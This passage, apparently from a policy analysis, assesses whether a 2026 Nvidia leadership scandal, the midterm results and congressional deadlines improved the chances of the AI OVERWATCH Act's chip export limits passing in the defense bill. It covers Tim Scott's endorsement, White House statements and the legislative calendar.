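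Still, much had changed since September. Around the time of Xi's visit, Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House to get the chip provisions removed or softened, as Mills described. Ten weeks later, Huang was under oath, and a senator was challenging him over whether he now favored the legislation. Whatever he privately wanted, openly campaigning against the bill would have looked terrible while negotiators were settling the text.

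Other Republicans also criticized Huang harshly. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance, not naivety, and Pete Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. Ricketts had sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act but Britt had not, so her criticism is a small sign that hostility to Nvidia had spread beyond the bill's original backers.

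### Each approval before and after

| Approval | November 7 | December 7 | Probable effect of the scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Scott's consent | Not publicly given | Given on December 3 | Substantial, though the election and the deadline also pushed him |
| Agreement among the negotiators | Not given | Reportedly given, but no text published | Substantial, because Nvidia's lobbying became harder |
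| Final House vote | Needed | Still needed | Small |
| Final Senate vote, normally with 60 votes to end debate | Needed | Still needed | Small |
| Trump's signature or acquiescence | Uncertain | Uncertain | Raised the political cost of a veto |

The scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive could do little to change the two floor votes because Congress was divided over the defense bill for reasons other than chips. The House vote in July was "largely party-line" (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. The scandal may have made some Democrats a little more willing to vote for a defense bill with chip limits, but there is no sign yet of how many.

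### What else could explain the change

All three chip measures were already in the Senate's package by July, as Chow reported at the time, so the scandal cannot explain why the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the negotiation. The news about Huang broke at the same stage at which the GAIN AI Act had earlier failed.

Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and, by all accounts, kept the AI OVERWATCH Act in 2026, though both had the same lead sponsor and faced the same White House and the same lobbying by Nvidia. Two important things had changed by 2026, the midterm defeat and the scandal, but they came only five days apart. If Scott had endorsed the bills on November 5, between the two events, the election would be the obvious explanation. He did nothing public in those five days, so the timing cannot separate the two causes.

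The election gave Republicans reasons to accept the bill that were independent of the scandal. Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee in January, and she could bring back S. 4456 with its open-ended ban. A Republican who preferred a milder law could get one by accepting an 18-month ban now. Republican leaders also wanted to finish the defense bill before they lost control of the Senate, and they needed Democratic votes to do it.

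The final text may help show which pressure mattered more. If Democrats also got much of what they wanted on Iran or spending, the chip provisions would look like one concession among several. If they got little else, the scandal would more likely be the reason the provisions survived. This test is imperfect because chip limits had Republican sponsors and were always among the easier concessions to make.

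The deadline could also explain Scott's endorsement, or at least its timing. Bloomberg reported that negotiators expected to release the defense package as soon as that week, so they needed his answer by then regardless of the scandal. They had also softened one of the three bills, the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised one allowed it with American permission. Scott may have been waiting for changes like that.

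A weaker explanation is that Nvidia stopped fighting because it had so little business left to lose in China. Its licensed sales there had been even smaller before the third quarter, and it still lobbied against the bill in September. It was presumably protecting the chance of larger sales later, including Blackwell chips, which was still worth protecting in December. Nvidia also stopped shipping to China only after Huang resigned, so the scandal may have partly caused the halt.

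Evidence of smuggling was building before the affair became public. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and prosecutors had already brought large smuggling cases. New disclosures might have pushed Congress toward tighter controls even without the affair. But the affair gave the subject a famous central figure and weeks of daily coverage, which a routine indictment of a server dealer would not have done.

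Public opinion is weaker evidence here than Banks suggested. He said on December 5 that over 60 percent of Americans did not want the highest-end chips sent to China. In the survey he cited, which the Ronald Reagan Institute published on December 3, 57 percent said the government should strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent said it should not, according to Prokerala. The higher figure, 64 percent, came from a broader question about whether semiconductor trade policy should put stopping China from gaining a military advantage ahead of letting American companies sell abroad. Both results favor the sponsors, but they don't show that opinion moved after November 8 because they include no earlier figures for comparison.

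The evidence suggests that the scandal helped a bill that already had good prospects. Its clearest effect was probably to weaken Nvidia's ability to get the bill removed quietly, which had depended on Huang's standing in Washington and the White House's willingness to be seen helping him. The election explains Republicans' willingness to deal with Democrats at least as well as the scandal does, and either could explain Scott's decision.

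### Trump and the White House

Trump stood by Huang throughout the scandal. He called Huang twice during the two weeks Huang was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board. When the board reinstated Huang, Trump called the decision "correct and proper" and said that the country needed his leadership. With that kind of access, Huang could still ask Trump to stop the bill.

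Trump's support for Huang did not necessarily mean that he opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, however, and he had not publicly linked the two. His support may even have helped the bill. Lawmakers had a reason to move on after Huang resigned, but his return with the president's help gave them a new grievance, which Schumer and others used within hours.

The administration's statements on policy after November 8 all avoided the bill:

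- On November 16 the Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) presented it as a restriction on remote access to advanced chips. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, pointed out that it gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.
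- On November 29 Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, said controls would be "tightened up" if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also expected stricter procedures for the next generation of chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026), and he played down the questions about Huang.
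- On December 6 Mike Waltz, the incoming press secretary, said that sending China technology it should never have was "banned by law".

These statements may mean that the White House is preparing to accept tighter controls, or they may be an argument that Congress need not act because the executive branch is already handling the matter. Hassett's promise depended on a finding that the administration itself would make. The Commerce rule leaves the important choices to Lutnick, and the bill would take some of them away from him.

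Waltz's claim was also too strong, because no statute bans sales of H200s or Blackwell chips to China, and BIS could license either. The claim could still make a veto hard for the White House to explain, since the bill would outlaw some of the sales that the president's own spokesman says are already illegal. Prokerala's *Incoming White House press secretary says China chip exports 'banned by law'* also quotes Waltz as saying he had "no doubt the president's policies are absolutely sound". He expected the new Congress to conduct oversight "probably pretty aggressively", but took no position on the legislation.

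The White House's silence was probably a better sign for the bill than it seemed. If the White House wanted the provisions removed, it had good reason to tell Republican negotiators before the text was final, as it had in 2025. As of December 7, no comparable effort had come to light since the scandal broke. But this kind of lobbying happens in private, and the public learned of Nvidia's September campaign only because Politico reported it.

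### The remaining calendar

The current Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Trump would have ten days to sign or veto the defense bill, so it would have to reach him by December 22 for that period to run out before Congress ends. If it arrived later, he could kill it by doing nothing.

Overriding an actual veto would take more time. In 2020 Congress took nine days to override Trump's veto of the defense bill. If he took his full ten days to veto this year's bill and Congress again needed nine to override him, Congress would have to send him the bill by about December 14. After that date, the chip provisions would depend increasingly on Trump being willing to sign the bill, or on Congress working faster over the holidays than it did in 2020.

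The scandal also gave him no reason to drop his threat to sign nothing before the SAVE America Act.

Lutnick will testify on December 17, in the middle of this period. Damaging answers about H200 approvals could strengthen the case for the bill. But the negotiators should have settled its terms by then, and a new dispute over those terms would take time the sponsors do not have.

### The latest position

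The sponsors were confident in the first week of December. At the Reagan National Defense Forum on December 5, Banks said the hearing had "made the case about why we have to pass that legislation now" and described passing the export controls as "what we're about to do". He called his bill "SI Overwatch", apparently replacing "AI" with the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". Anyone searching the final text for the provision may need to look for both names.

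In a Fox News interview on December 7, Scott said that three major bills could accompany the next legislation that Congress passed and the president signed. EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* reports that he was confident they could pass in December. He spoke mostly about tracking chips, overseeing access to them in Southeast Asia and questioning Nvidia's directors, which again fits the other chip measures better than the AI OVERWATCH Act. But he also wanted exports to China to be harder, and he did not suggest splitting the package.

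As of December 7, neither chamber had voted on a final defense bill, and the White House had announced no position on the AI OVERWATCH Act. The compromise text had apparently not been published. On December 8, the House Armed Services Committee's page for the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, listed only the House version. This is weak evidence, since the committee could have released a compromise elsewhere first, but Banks also described the measure as unfinished business on December 5.

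The chance that some version of the AI OVERWATCH Act becomes law before January 3 is now perhaps two in three, up from somewhat below even on November 7. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the defense bill itself will become law. The scandal probably accounts for around half of the improvement, though nobody can measure its share precisely. If the defense bill fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act in January, in a Senate where Schumer sets the schedule and Warren chairs the committee that handles it. A vote would be easier to get then, but the Act would no longer be attached to a defense bill that Trump may be reluctant to veto.
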